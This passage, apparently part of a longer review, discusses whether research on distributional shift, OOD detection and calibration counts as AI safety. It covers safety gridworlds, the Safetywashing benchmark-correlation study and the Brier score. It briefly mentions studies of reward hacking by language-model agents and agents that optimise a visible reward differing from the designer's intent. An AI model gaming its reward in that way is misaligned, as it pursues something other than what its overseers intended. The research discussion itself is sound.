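The lava world is also tiny, and the shift it tests is one small change to one map. Leike and colleagues presented the gridworlds as minimal checks. An algorithm that fails them is unlikely to be safe in a more complicated setting, but passing them does little to show that an algorithm is safe.

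Researchers now use the gridworlds to test language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes giving models the grid as text and the available actions, without telling them the objective, the rewards or what counts as safe. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of the gridworlds and adds more realistic counterparts, such as a database migration. It focuses on cases where the visible reward may differ from what the designer wants. In the lava world the two are identical, and the difficulty comes only from the changed map.

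### Disagreement over whether this is safety research

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* argues for counting both tasks as safety research. It divides the field into four areas and places anomaly detection and calibration under monitoring. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argued that people who can't tell when to trust a system may defer to it too much and give up control. They also wanted anomaly detectors to catch deliberate misuse, since people who misuse a system have a reason to try new methods. Hendrycks had co-written the baseline paper, and his co-authors John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt had co-written "Concrete Problems", so they were partly judging their own earlier work.

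They were not satisfied with the progress, however, because detectors for large images still could not reliably flag random noise, and calibration was still harder on data unlike the training data than on ordinary test data. In a separate area, robustness, they called for research on agents that competently carry out the wrong routine, such as a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. An OOD detector may not help much here, because the request can be ordinary.

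Leike and colleagues concluded that faulty rewards should probably have a higher priority in safety research than robustness to distributional shift. An agent that copes better with a changed environment usually collects more reward, so it has an incentive to become robust, but it has no incentive to correct a fault in the reward itself.

The argument is stronger for behaviour than for detection. A developer will notice a robot that keeps falling into things and has good reason to fix it. A confident misdiagnosis may not lower any metric the developer sees until someone re-examines the patient, so the developer is under less pressure to correct it.

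Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to settle such disputes by measurement. The title refers to presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety. They computed a capability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, then checked how closely the models' rankings on safety benchmarks matched their ranking by capability. About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. They argued that researchers should concentrate on problems that won't be solved just by making models more capable.

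For calibration, the answer depended on the measure. They used the RMS calibration error, which resembles the ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging. Its rank correlation with accuracy was only 20% across the chat models and 15% across 44 image classifiers. For the Brier score, the correlations were 96% and 99%. The reason is that the Brier score has two parts:

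Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a · (1 − a)

Here c is the stated confidence and a is the accuracy of predictions made at that confidence. The (a − c)² part measures calibration, and the other part shrinks as a model becomes very accurate. A perfectly calibrated model that is always 80% confident scores 0.16, while one that is always 95% confident scores about 0.05, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated even though neither has any calibration error. Ren and colleagues considered the Brier score acceptable for comparing corrections to a single model, but misleading for comparing different models.

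Calibration therefore passes Ren and colleagues' test as a distinct safety problem. By contrast, accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers find difficult, had a 98% correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. This fits Leike and colleagues' expectation that systems will cope better with unusual inputs as they improve in general, but calibration doesn't seem to improve in the same way. The test cannot show that calibration matters, and Ren and colleagues acknowledged that most arguments against working on it are that it is too easy or not important enough.

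*Safetywashing* leaves OOD detection largely unresolved. Ren and colleagues excluded anomaly detection, which they listed among the areas without well-established benchmarks. This is surprising, since OpenOOD already existed. About OOD detection, they said only that researchers commonly compare methods on the same classifier, which keeps a better classifier from being mistaken for a better detector. They doubted that this practice would last if a popular measure rose with capability, and noted that research on corrupted images had drifted away from measures that controlled for capability.

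Earlier results suggest the concern is reasonable, but they don't show a consistent relationship. Retraining the baseline's CIFAR-10 network made the same score much better at detecting noise, but ODIN did worse on CIFAR-10 with the more accurate of its two networks.

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which led the *Safetywashing* study, and he made the main decisions about the study's framing. Its favourable assessment of calibration is therefore not independent, though others can easily check the correlations.

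Liu and colleagues defend the connection between shift and safety on different grounds. They criticize earlier work for treating it as a loose analogy, and match particular causes of shift to particular safety problems by comparing their definitions. They link unseen classes to trustworthiness, because a system that can express uncertainty about them is safer to rely on. In one of their examples, a car sees a lifelike picture of a person on a billboard and should not confidently take it for a pedestrian.

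Liu and colleagues also connect shift to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A driving agent trained where traffic jams occur only by day may learn to associate jams with daylight and then fail at night. They interpret this as the agent having learned a different objective from the intended one, so methods that remove misleading associations might also help with alignment.

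Matching definitions don't show that a method will carry over, and Liu and colleagues leave much of that question to future research. Their idea of safety is also so broad that almost any work on distributional shift would count as safety research. It includes "AI democracy", meaning wider access to AI research, which they link to shift through methods for training on smaller datasets.
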